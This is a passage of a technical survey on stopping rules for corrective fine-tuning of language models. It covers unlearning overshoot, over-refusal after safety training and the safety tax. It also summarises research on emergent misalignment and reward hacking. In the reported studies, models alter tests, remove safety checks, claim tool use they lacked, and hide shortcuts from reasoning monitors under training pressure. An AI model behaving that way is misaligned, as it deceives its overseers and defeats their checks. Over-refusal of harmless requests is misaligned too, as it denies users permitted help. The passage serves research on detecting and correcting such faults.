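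If the model learned the target in its main training, there is no earlier version to go back to. Let γ be the amount by which the target score must fall. The argument rests on three assumptions about the region around the original weights:

1. Moving the weights by a distance D changes the target score by at most K · D.
2. At the original weights, the score for retained knowledge can improve at a rate of at most ε₀ per unit of distance, because the model is already close to its best.
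3. Any move of distance D also incurs a penalty of at least μD²/2 on the retained score, whatever its direction.

By the first assumption, the weights must move at least γ/K. Over that distance the possible improvement grows in proportion to D and the penalty in proportion to D², so for a long enough move the penalty wins. Provided that ε₀ is less than μγ/2K,

retention cost ≥ μγ²/2K² − ε₀γ/K > 0

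With the invented values K = 10, μ = 5, ε₀ = 0.1 and γ = 2, the weights must move at least 0.2 and the retained score must fall by at least 0.08. If the developer wants twice as much forgetting, the score must fall by at least 0.36, which is 4.5 times as much.

Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is strong. It rules out any direction in which the weights can move without hurting retained knowledge, and a network with billions of weights may well have many such directions. The theorem gives conditions under which loss is unavoidable, but doesn't show that real models meet them. If they do, a drop in capability is not by itself evidence of overshoot, and a harm boundary set at zero loss would end every run before the correction was complete.

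Their experiments support the distinction between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge. They applied NPO with identical settings to real faces and landmarks and to invented ones that they had added by fine-tuning. Performance on the invented ones collapsed within the first epoch, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. A number of epochs that suits pretrained knowledge could therefore overshoot badly on knowledge added by fine-tuning. TOFU's author profiles are also invented, so stopping times from that benchmark may not carry over to real books or people.

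### Forgetting that draws attention

Excessive forgetting can make the forgotten data conspicuous, as with the Harry Potter sentence that becomes suspiciously improbable. Researchers on unlearning call this the *Streisand effect*, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 to remove a photograph of her house from a public collection. The publicity led far more people to look at it.

Because of this effect, the stopping time must fall within a window. In the earlier invented example, the loss on a passage of ordinary prose starts at 0.2, rises by 0.5 per checkpoint and should end at 2.5. If retrained models give the passage losses with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an attacker flags any loss more than three standard deviations from 2.5, the passage goes unflagged only when its loss is between 1.6 and 3.4, which happens at checkpoints 3 to 6. At checkpoint 12 its loss is 6.2, more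 than 12 standard deviations too high. Before unlearning, its loss was less than 8 standard deviations too low, so the passage has become easier to spot.

This can happen to a whole forget set. Wang and colleagues tried gradient ascent in six settings. In one, where the small model Phi-1.5 was trained to forget 20 TOFU authors, the logarithm of the p-value fell from −39.0 to −45.3, meaning that the unlearned model was easier to tell from a retrained one than the original had been. In the other five, the model ended closer to the retrained one than it began, but in three of them its general utility score was zero.

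How much this matters depends on the purpose of the correction. If somebody has asked a company to delete their medical record, evidence that the record was once in the training data may itself be a breach of privacy. A developer who removes instructions for making a weapon has less reason to hide that the model could once produce them.

### Over-refusal as safety training continues

Safety fine-tuning overshoots by teaching the model to refuse too much. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to cues in harmful training prompts that the model learns to associate with refusal. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" appear in requests for help with attacks, but also in ordinary questions about databases. If the training data contain few harmless uses of a cue, the loss does little to discourage the model from refusing whenever that cue appears.

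The most direct evidence on the amount of training comes from Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The preferred answers were safe responses to dangerous requests. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on increasing numbers of pairs, then measured refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

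For three of the models, refusals stayed fairly stable up to about 6,500 pairs. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they rose sharply after 2,000 pairs and passed 20 per cent close to 4,000. Most of the safety gain had come in the first 2,000, so the later pairs added little safety and many more refusals. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then trained two of the models on up to 100,000 pairs. At 50,000, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35 per cent of the main set and 70 per cent of a harder subset. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 remained stable throughout. The larger datasets included material from other sources, so their composition changed as well as their size.

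The choice of capability test mattered as much as the amount of data. The 70-billion-parameter Llama performed as well on multiple-choice benchmarks after the main training runs as before, but its score dropped sharply on a test that required written answers. A developer who monitored only multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this drop. The written test is scored by counting words shared with a reference answer, so a change of style can lower the score, but Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues think the new refusals explain much of the drop.

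Corrections that aim to reduce over-refusal can overshoot too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports such a training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with results after one, two, three and five epochs. Going from three epochs to five still raised the rate of helpful answers on four of five over-refusal benchmarks, but the model as a whole began to get worse, with a score for response quality falling from 51.8 to 44.3.

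Better training data can improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless prompts, each written as a close twin of a harmful one. At epoch 4, the addition had cut refusals of new harmless twins from 32.9 to 4.2 per cent, and refusals of the harmful versions from 91.9 to 87.7 per cent. *STAR-1* (2025) reports a similar result in two reasoning models. Adding 915 harmless examples to 1,000 safety examples raised the share of borderline but safe questions that the models answered from 68.9 to 78.1 per cent, and lowered the average safety rate from 94.0 to 90.3 per cent. In both cases usefulness rose by more than safety fell, which stopping at a different epoch might not have achieved.

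### The safety tax

Models trained to reason step by step before answering can lose some of that ability in safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave this loss its name. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it formally. If J(θ) is the model's reasoning performance with weights θ, and θ₀ are the weights before safety training, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and the tax is the size of the drop when Δ is negative. The definition does not separate the loss that the correction required from the loss due to overshoot.

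Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples. They compared two datasets. Every DirectRefusal example contains the same short thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about each request. The table gives average accuracy on three math and science benchmarks, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

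| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain removed fewer harmful answers and did less damage to reasoning. Losing reasoning ability does not guarantee a gain in safety. When Huang and colleagues applied SafeChain to another model, LIMO-32B, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

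These figures come from the end of training, so they don't show whether the capability loss built up evenly or came in one epoch, or whether a shorter run would have kept most of the safety and lost less capability. There is good evidence, though, that the choice of data affects the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the idea that models lose reasoning ability because the safety examples don't resemble their own writing. Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples to match the model's own style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 per cent over ordinary fine-tuning while maintaining safety, and the capability loss was larger for data further from the model's own distribution. A developer who sees a large loss should probably look at the data before adjusting the stopping rule.

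### Training back after an overshoot

A developer who has trained a model too far might hope to undo the damage with more training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied something close to this in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 390 examples to give harmful answers, then on 950 examples to be safe again, and repeated the cycle five times. After each stage they measured the model's general ability and the share of 1,900 dangerous questions it answered unsafely.

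General ability declined modestly over the five rounds. Both kinds of training also became less effective, with the harmful stages producing fewer unsafe answers each time and the safety stages leaving more of them behind. With a different safety dataset, the first correction cut unsafe answers only from 74 to 63 per cent, and in later rounds the rate stayed at about 77 per cent whatever the researchers did. The two stages did not cancel out even when the researchers used the same 390 examples for both and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

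Reloading a saved checkpoint is therefore a much better remedy for overshoot than training in the opposite direction. Reloading restores the old weights exactly, whereas further training adds another change to the existing ones, and Yu and colleagues' experiments showed that side effects can depend heavily on a model's training history.

The study also applied safety training to models that hardly needed it. Gemma 2 gave unsafe answers to only about 2 per cent of the dangerous questions, and most attempts to make it harmful failed. Three of the six safety training methods made these largely unharmed models give more unsafe answers.

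Some of the measured loss of ability was less serious than it looked. After one of the harmful stages, the scoring program marked 21.6 per cent of Llama's answers on a reading test wrong because they were in the wrong format. The tests for collateral capability loss are proxies too, so a developer who stops a run because of them should check what has gone wrong.

### A rising score and falling quality

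The clearest evidence of overshoot comes from work on reward models. A *reward model* is a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers train language models to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, so that they could observe the true score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's ratings, then trained a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

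Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, so that d measures how far training has gone. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for high-scoring answers, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. The peak comes where log d = a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. At d = 4 it is still 1.23, but at d = 7.4 it is back to zero. A small overshoot costs little on a curve like this, and a large one loses everything that the training gained.

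Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. The penalty worked like early stopping, ending the drift sooner without improving the gold score at a given distance. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall, often within the first epoch, in DPO and related methods, which use no separate reward model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues list this among DPO's known weaknesses.

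In a corrective fine-tune, the proxy score can be a refusal rate or a forget-set loss. The developer sees it improve at every checkpoint but has no gold score to show which checkpoint was best.

### Sudden damage between checks

On a smooth curve like Gao's, a developer who checks a little late still has a usable model. Gradient ascent leaves less room for delay. Suppose the acceptable checkpoints span a window of three consecutive steps and the developer tests the model every 12 steps, the length of an epoch in Wang and colleagues' runs. If the window is equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the tests, a test lands inside it only one time in four. Otherwise the developer sees an uncorrected model at one test and a damaged one at the next, and can't rewind to an acceptable checkpoint because nobody saved the ones in between.

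Smaller steps can widen the window for stopping. Chew and colleagues found that one method appeared to do nothing at a learning rate of 0.00001 and beat a rival by a wide margin at five times that rate, so a step count is hard to interpret without the learning rate. The developer can also monitor a measure that takes little compute, such as the loss on the retain set, at every step and run more demanding tests only at occasional checkpoints. The retain loss would reveal a collapse like that of gradient ascent, in which everything fails at once, but it could easily miss a rise in refusals unless the retain set includes harmless prompts that look dangerous.

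## Stopping too early: corrections that only look complete

Because extra training can reduce capability, a developer has good reason to stop as soon as the model passes a test, but the model may still misbehave outside that test. Much of the evidence comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

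Emergent misalignment is convenient for studying corrections that stop too early because the researchers induced the fault themselves. They know which data caused it and therefore where to look for traces of it after a correction, whereas the developer of an ordinary faulty model often doesn't.

### Similar scores, different remains

Wang and colleagues corrected such a model by fine-tuning it on secure code. This lowered its main misalignment score to 0.1 per cent in 35 steps, but did not fully restore its behaviour on wider tests. Fine-tuning it instead on accurate health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, lowered the score to 0.5 per cent, also in 35 steps.

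The two corrections look almost equally good on the 44 test questions, but by the end of training, the model corrected with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of bad behaviour to other topics, while training on the original subject does more to reverse the behaviour that caused the spread.

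The same score can miss a fault. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in training through a shortcut, such as altering the tests that check a program. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of this, and the resulting model scored zero on their main measure of misalignment. But compared with a model trained on honest solutions, it more often pretended to have used tools it lacked, removed safety checks that got in the way of its task, and made up facts about events after its training data ended. A developer who tried to correct this model using the 44 questions as the stop statistic would stop before the first training step.

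*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with openly available models, found similarly uneven results. Models that had learned to cheat were severely misaligned on some tests, but misalignment rates were not high or consistent across all tests.

### Ten thousand corrective examples

Perhaps 35 steps were too few. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried corrections of up to 2,500 steps, with four examples per step. They took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, with a separate run for each amount and three random seeds. They asked each model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and sampled 100 answers to each.

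More conversations meant fewer misaligned answers, and after 10,000 the rate was near zero (reported as 0.1 per cent in one part of the paper and zero in another). The model also did about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers then asked the eight questions again with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data. This time 0.41 per cent of the answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none under the same instruction.

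Across the three models, 0.41 per cent of 2,400 answers is about ten bad answers, most of them to two of the eight questions. If we treat the answers as independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent. Even the top of that range is far below the rates in the original work on insecure code, where 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, rising to 65 per cent when the prompts evoked coding. The corrected model would meet the invented run's tolerance of 1 per cent even with the coding instruction. But a million such prompts would produce roughly 4,000 malicious answers, which a company expecting that many prompts might find unacceptable.

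The remnant may have survived so much training because, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest, a model trained on insecure code both shifts its general tendencies and learns tendencies that depend on cues, such as a code template. Training on ordinary conversations counters the general shift, but those conversations contain few of the cues, so it may not erase what the model does when a cue appears. The coding instruction brings out harmful advice and extreme opinions on many topics besides code.

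Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case in which more of the misalignment remained. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used chat-like prompts to give safety training to models that had learned to reward hack. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent. A developer who tested only with the kind of prompt used in training would have seen no misalignment and stopped.

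### Too few answers, or the wrong prompts

A test can miss a remnant because the developer sampled too few answers. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer at a rate of 0.41 per cent requires a sample of

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.0041) ≈ 730

A test with 300 answers would come out clean 29 per cent of the time. Since the rate is uncertain, the required number of answers could be anywhere from about 370 to 1,500.

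The 730 answers are enough only if every prompt includes the coding instruction. If only a fraction w of the test prompts include it, and the model never misbehaves without it, the overall rate of misbehavior is w × 0.0041 and the number of answers needed rises to about 730/w.

| Test prompts with the coding instruction | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one |
|---|---|
| All | 730 |
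| One in ten | 7,300 |
| One in a hundred | 73,000 |
| None | No number is enough |

Only the shortage of answers is a statistical problem. A developer can solve it with a larger sample or a stricter error rate, and stopping rules from clinical trials can help the developer use that sample well. These methods don't help when the test leaves out the prompts that matter, so the last row of the table stays the same wherever the developer sets the stopping boundary.

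A developer who still has the bad training data can look through it and write test prompts that resemble it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned a fishing trip instead.

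Other cues are much harder to guess. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the unwanted behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues used this on data that would otherwise have taught GPT-4.1 to adopt a Hitler persona under a particular answer format. The added instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With no instruction at test time, most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the models gave that name in many of their answers. A tester looking for a hidden persona would probably not think to try that instruction.

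Even with the right cue, the score on a single question is a poor basis for deciding when to stop. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations, average misalignment under the coding instruction rose with the share of insecure code. On some individual questions, however, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. A developer who tested only one of those questions could therefore see a lower misalignment score from a model trained on a larger share of insecure code.

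### Signs inside the model

Bad answers may be rare or depend on an unknown cue, so it would help to have a way to measure the problem without waiting for one. Wang and colleagues looked for such a measurement with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million, drawn from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared each feature's activity before and after training on bad data, then strengthened or weakened the features whose activity had increased most to test their effects.

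The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the faulty models. The change in its activity also perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models in the first set they examined.

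They then trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad ones in different proportions. With insecure code, the main misalignment score rose above zero only when 75 per cent of the examples were bad. With subtly wrong health advice, 25 per cent was enough. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to reward hack, which also had a misalignment score of zero.

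An active feature may indicate a real fault even when a model trained on 5 per cent insecure code gets a clean score. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on only 5 per cent insecure code, and those models misbehaved under the coding instruction. This makes a false alarm less likely, though the comparison is loose because Wang and colleagues diluted their insecure code with secure code, while Dubiński and colleagues used conversations.

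Measuring a feature's activity also takes fewer samples, because every prompt gives a reading, whereas a rare misaligned answer takes hundreds of samples to find. Wang and colleagues could distinguish aligned from misaligned models by the average increase in activity on one prompt. However, they found the feature by starting from a misbehaviour they already knew about. Using only the training data, they did show that the toxic persona feature was among the 100 whose activity increased most, but somebody would still have had to recognise its importance. The mixtures show how the feature behaves as misalignment sets in, but a developer who wanted to stop a correction when the feature's activity returned to normal would first need to check that it falls at the same pace as the misbehaviour, including misbehaviour that needs a cue.

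### Forty examples and the length of an answer

Other researchers doubt that these corrections mean much, even when the score improves quickly. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, alternately on bad and good financial advice, using 6,000 questions that each had a risky answer and a safe one. They measured misalignment as the share of 400 answers, 50 to each of eight harmless questions, that were malicious but coherent.

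The risky advice made the model misaligned, and just 40 safe examples sharply reduced the rate of misalignment. The model then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. A developer would probably have taken this for a fast and durable correction.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to match, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the corrected model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They don't establish how length produced the effect. Forty long answers contain more words to learn from than 40 short ones, so they amount to more training. The model may also have picked up a habit of writing long, careful answers, which makes a blunt malicious one less likely. In that case the score fell partly because the style had changed.

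This evidence comes from one model with 14 billion parameters, so it does not show that length explains GPT-4o's 35-step recovery. But it is a reason to test a correction against a control in which the new answers match the old ones in length and format, to see how much of the improvement remains.

Rao and colleagues also tried a standard benchmark of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of the misalignment. Models with this fault mostly give harmful answers to harmless questions, and their answers to harmful ones change little. A refusal rate could therefore look normal before, during and after the correction.

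An internal measurement needs the same evidence behind it as an external one. Rao and colleagues found internal signs less useful than Wang and colleagues did. Rao's team trained only a small set of added weights and measured how sharply these changed direction during training. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn to the start of misalignment, but Rao's team found repeated turns in later phases of training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A stopping rule based on these turns would have ended training at arbitrary points.

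### What comes back after light retraining

A more direct way to check for traces of what the correction removed is to briefly retrain a copy of the corrected model on the same kind of material. Almost any model can learn such material, so the result means little without a control model that never contained it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues included such a control in their backdoor experiments. One training step revived the trigger in the edited classifier but had almost no effect on a classifier that had never contained the backdoor. This difference is strong evidence that the edit disconnected the behaviour but left most of the underlying mechanism in place.

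For a correction still in progress, the developer could run this test on copies of several checkpoints and then discard the copies. If the control needs 200 steps to reach a given level and the corrected model needs 20, the corrected model started with nine tenths of the learning already done. As the correction removes more of that learning, the two step counts should converge. Language models usually have no control that never saw the material, but the developer can measure how quickly the same model learns comparable new facts. This is only a rough substitute, because sets of facts differ in how hard they are to learn.

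Slow relearning is weaker evidence than fast relearning. Rao and colleagues corrected a model with long answers, and it resisted a second round of bad training, but the resistance vanished when they matched the answer lengths. When Zhang, Li and colleagues ran repeated cycles on Llama 3.1, harmful training became less effective each time, but so did safety training. A model can be slow to relearn because it has become harder to train in general. Developers should therefore treat fast relearning as a reason to continue the correction or change the method, but slow relearning isn't enough to declare the correction complete.

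### When training acts on the stop statistic

The clean results so far came from tests that missed part of the problem, but training can also make a good test worse. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Training that acts directly on this reasoning can remove those signs without removing the cheating, as happened in one training run at Google.

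*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training could not act on the reasoning, the model talked about shortcuts roughly as often throughout, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less.

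If we treat the 26 per cent as an increase in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen a 61 per cent fall and concluded that the correction was going well, even though the number of shortcuts had risen.

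In general, a monitor of this kind measures a product:

observed rate = r × q

where r is the true rate of bad behaviour and q is the probability that the monitor notices a given case. A developer who reads a falling rate as progress is assuming that q stays the same. That is reasonable while training has no influence on what the monitor reads. Once training penalises the evidence, it can reduce the product by lowering q, which may be easier to learn than giving up the shortcut.

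The confidence bound goes wrong in the same way. Suppose a clean sample puts an upper bound of 1 per cent on shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning. With the same sample size and error rate, the bound on all shortcuts is about 1.1 per cent when q is 0.888, as at the start of Google's run, and 1.6 per cent when q is 0.636, as at the end. If q fell to 0.1, the bound would be 10 per cent.

A penalty can have this effect without targeting shortcuts. In the open-model replication, the researchers sometimes added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its original behaviour. Models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem, presumably because the penalty kept the text close to what the original model would have written. However, emergent misalignment was worse without the penalty.

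Unlearning developers face this problem whenever they use the loss on the forget set to decide when to stop, because gradient ascent directly changes that loss. The loss can mislead them badly. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with two wordings of the same unsafe answer, the targeted wording became improbable in every model, but the other often did not. A better stop statistic would use material that the training never touches, such as new wordings or an inspection of finished solutions. The developer should also check q during the run by having people examine a sample of outputs that the monitor passed as clean. If they find more missed cases at later checkpoints, the observed rates are no longer comparable across checkpoints.

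## Early-stopping rules that developers use now

According to Di Gennaro and colleagues, developers usually run unlearning for a number of epochs fixed in advance, then choose among the saved checkpoints. Other rules track a stop statistic during the run and end it when the statistic reaches a threshold. All of these rules rely on assumptions that don't appear in their formulas and often fail in a corrective fine-tune.

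### A fixed budget, with the choice left until later

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark of fictitious authors in *TOFU* and ran each of four unlearning methods for five epochs. They also tried ten epochs with one small model and the smallest forget set. No method met their standard for successful forgetting, so a longer budget would not have helped.

With a fixed budget, the threshold is the number of epochs, and the developer uses the stop statistic only to pick a checkpoint. This rule assumes that at least one saved checkpoint is acceptable and that the tests can identify it. *ShadowBench* used a grid that gave up to 15 candidates per method. The top-scoring candidate tends to look better than it is, because its score may partly reflect a lucky sample of test prompts. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer has to test that candidate again on new prompts.

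*H2DF* (2026) uses a more specific criterion. It gives each item in the forget set its own target range, then uses 200 validation examples to select the saved checkpoint at which the share of items still below their range is closest to half. The researchers chose this criterion before the full evaluation, so they did not select the checkpoint using the scores they reported. But the in-built target leaves about half of the items below their range, and the paper describes the criterion as a practical heuristic without claiming it is optimal.

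### Waiting for the error to stop improving

In ordinary training, early stopping prevents a model from fitting its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The developer measures the error on a validation set, which is data held out from training, at regular intervals. A *patience* rule ends the run when the error has not improved for a chosen number of checks, and returns the best checkpoint so far. Lutz Prechelt, in *Early Stopping – But When?* (1998), defined a related quantity called the generalisation loss:

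GL(t) = 100 · (E(t) / E_min(t) − 1)

where E(t) is the validation error after epoch t and E_min(t) is the lowest validation error up to then. With a threshold of 5, the developer stops once the error is more than 5 per cent above its best value.

Both rules assume that the validation error measures what the developer wants, and that it falls to a single minimum and then rises. In the invented run described at the beginning, the true bad-answer rate never rises, so a generalisation-loss rule would never stop the run, even with perfect measurements. A patience rule that allowed one check without improvement would stop at checkpoint 10 and return checkpoint 9, which has lost too much capability.

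Noise in real measurements can make the same patience rule stop too early. With 300 fresh prompts at each checkpoint, the number of bad answers would rise between checkpoints 4 and 5 about one time in six, even though the true rate falls from 2 to 1.2 per cent. The developer would then probably return checkpoint 4, which is not yet corrected. When failures are rare, a checkpoint may also give no bad answers, which makes E_min zero, so the formula for the generalisation loss divides by zero.

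*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) shows how early stopping can go wrong when the validation error measures the wrong thing. The experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, where memorisation is an unwanted side effect. Choosing checkpoints by validation perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, produced better perplexity but substantially more memorisation. Stopping when the model repeated too many word sequences from its training data reduced memorisation without a steep loss of performance.

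The assumption of a single minimum also fails in some unlearning runs. Maini and colleagues found that, with two methods that trained on retained data, forgetting first improved while general usefulness dropped sharply, then usefulness gradually recovered while forgetting got worse. A patience rule could end such a run at the first reversal, before the developer had seen usefulness recover.

### Thresholds from text the model never saw

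For memorised text, a more natural threshold is the score that the model gets on text it never trained on. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied gradient ascent until two scores had fallen to that level. (A *token* is a word or piece of a word.)

- *Memorisation accuracy* is the share of tokens in a passage that the model ranks as the most likely next token, given the true text before them.
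- *Extraction likelihood* measures how much of the passage the model produces by itself. The researchers give it the passage's opening, at every possible length, and let it continue. They count what share of the ten-token sequences in each continuation also occur in the true remainder, then take the average.

Jang and colleagues measured both scores on 10,000 unseen passages of 200 tokens each and used the averages as thresholds. The table shows results for GPT-Neo models trained to forget 32 passages at a time, averaged over five sets of passages. The dialogue score measures word overlap with reference replies.

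| Model parameters | Extraction likelihood: threshold, at stop (%) | Memorisation accuracy: threshold, at stop (%) | Dialogue score: before, at stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.99, 1.0 | 29.94, 27.4 | 9.4, 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 5.68, 1.9 | 33.27, 30.4 | 11.5, 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.53, 1.6 | 34.02, 31.0 | 11.5, 11.1 |

Extraction likelihood ended far below its threshold, apparently because the rule also required memorisation accuracy to fall below its own threshold, which took longer. The thresholds also don't measure how much other capability a model loses. Under the same rule, the smallest model lost nearly three quarters of its dialogue score, while the largest lost almost nothing. Models lost substantial general ability when they were trained to forget 128 passages at once, but almost none when Jang and colleagues split the passages into four groups and took each group to the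 threshold in turn.

An average over unseen text can be a poor reference for a particular passage. A model that was not trained on a given software licence may still predict most of its wording from other licences, so lowering its score to that average would overshoot. But a model that was not trained on an invented phone number would predict hardly any of its digits, so stopping at a memorisation accuracy of 33 per cent would leave part of the number in the model. Jang and colleagues also applied the thresholds to the average over each group of passages, which can hide passages that are above or below their own targets.

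Lee, Rim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* that both scores ignore probabilities. Suppose a secret is four tokens long, and at each one the model gives the right token a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.45. Memorisation accuracy is zero, but somebody who samples from the model has a 2.6 per cent chance (0.4⁴) of getting the whole secret in one attempt, and a 93 per cent chance of getting it at least once in 100. Lee and colleagues therefore use the average probability of the true tokens, which here is 0.40.

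Their paper also shows how uncertain such thresholds are. For the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues give a memorisation-accuracy threshold of 54.2 per cent, while Jang and colleagues give 33.27 per cent. A model that scored 45 per cent would have forgotten enough by the higher threshold but need more training by the lower one.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) uses a threshold rule. After each round of unlearning, the method measures a criterion such as verbatim memorisation. If the score is still above the threshold, it extends the training to another layer of the network and tries again. This limits damage when the score is accurate, but if the score stays high for an unrelated reason, the method keeps changing more of the model.

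### Rewinding to the right error

SCRUB, the method that pushes a model's predictions away from the original's on the forget set, tends to produce a very high error there. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, consider this desirable when the aim is to remove a bias, since the model should then never give the unwanted labels. For privacy it is a problem because of the Streisand effect. They therefore added a rewinding step and called the result SCRUB+R:

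1. Build a validation set that resembles the forget set. If the forget set contains only cats, for example, the validation set does too.
2. Run SCRUB to the end and save a checkpoint after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the validation set.
4. Return the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

The reasoning is that by the end of training the model has forgotten as much as it will. If it still classifies some validation images correctly, that must be due to general knowledge from the retained data, which a retrained model would also have. The validation error therefore estimates how often a retrained model would misclassify the forgotten images, without any retraining.

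This rule works only if the final model is undamaged, because damage raises that model's validation error, which the rule uses as its reference. Suppose a retrained model would misclassify 15 per cent of the forgotten images, but SCRUB has damaged the final model and its validation error is 22 per cent. If the saved checkpoints have forget errors of 8, 15, 23, 40 and 60 per cent, the rule returns the third, although the second was right. The rule also needs validation data comparable to the forget set, which are easy to find for pictures of cats and much harder to find for one person's medical history.

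Kurmanji and colleagues use the reference error as a practical defence against membership inference attacks. They don't define unlearning as agreement with a retrained model. They cite earlier work showing that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce nearly identical weights, and that retraining with different settings can produce different models. A stronger attack by Hayes and colleagues exposed the limits of the defence.

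### A p-value that rewards small tests

To get TOFU's p-value, Maini and colleagues calculate a *truth ratio* for each question about an author the model is meant to forget. This is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer, adjusted for length. A model that knows the answer has a low ratio. They then use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with those of a retrained model.

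The test looks for the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Let F_U(x) be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most x, and F_R(x) the same share for the retrained model. The statistic is

D = largest value over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

and with n questions for each model, the p-value is approximately

p = 2 · exp(−nD²)

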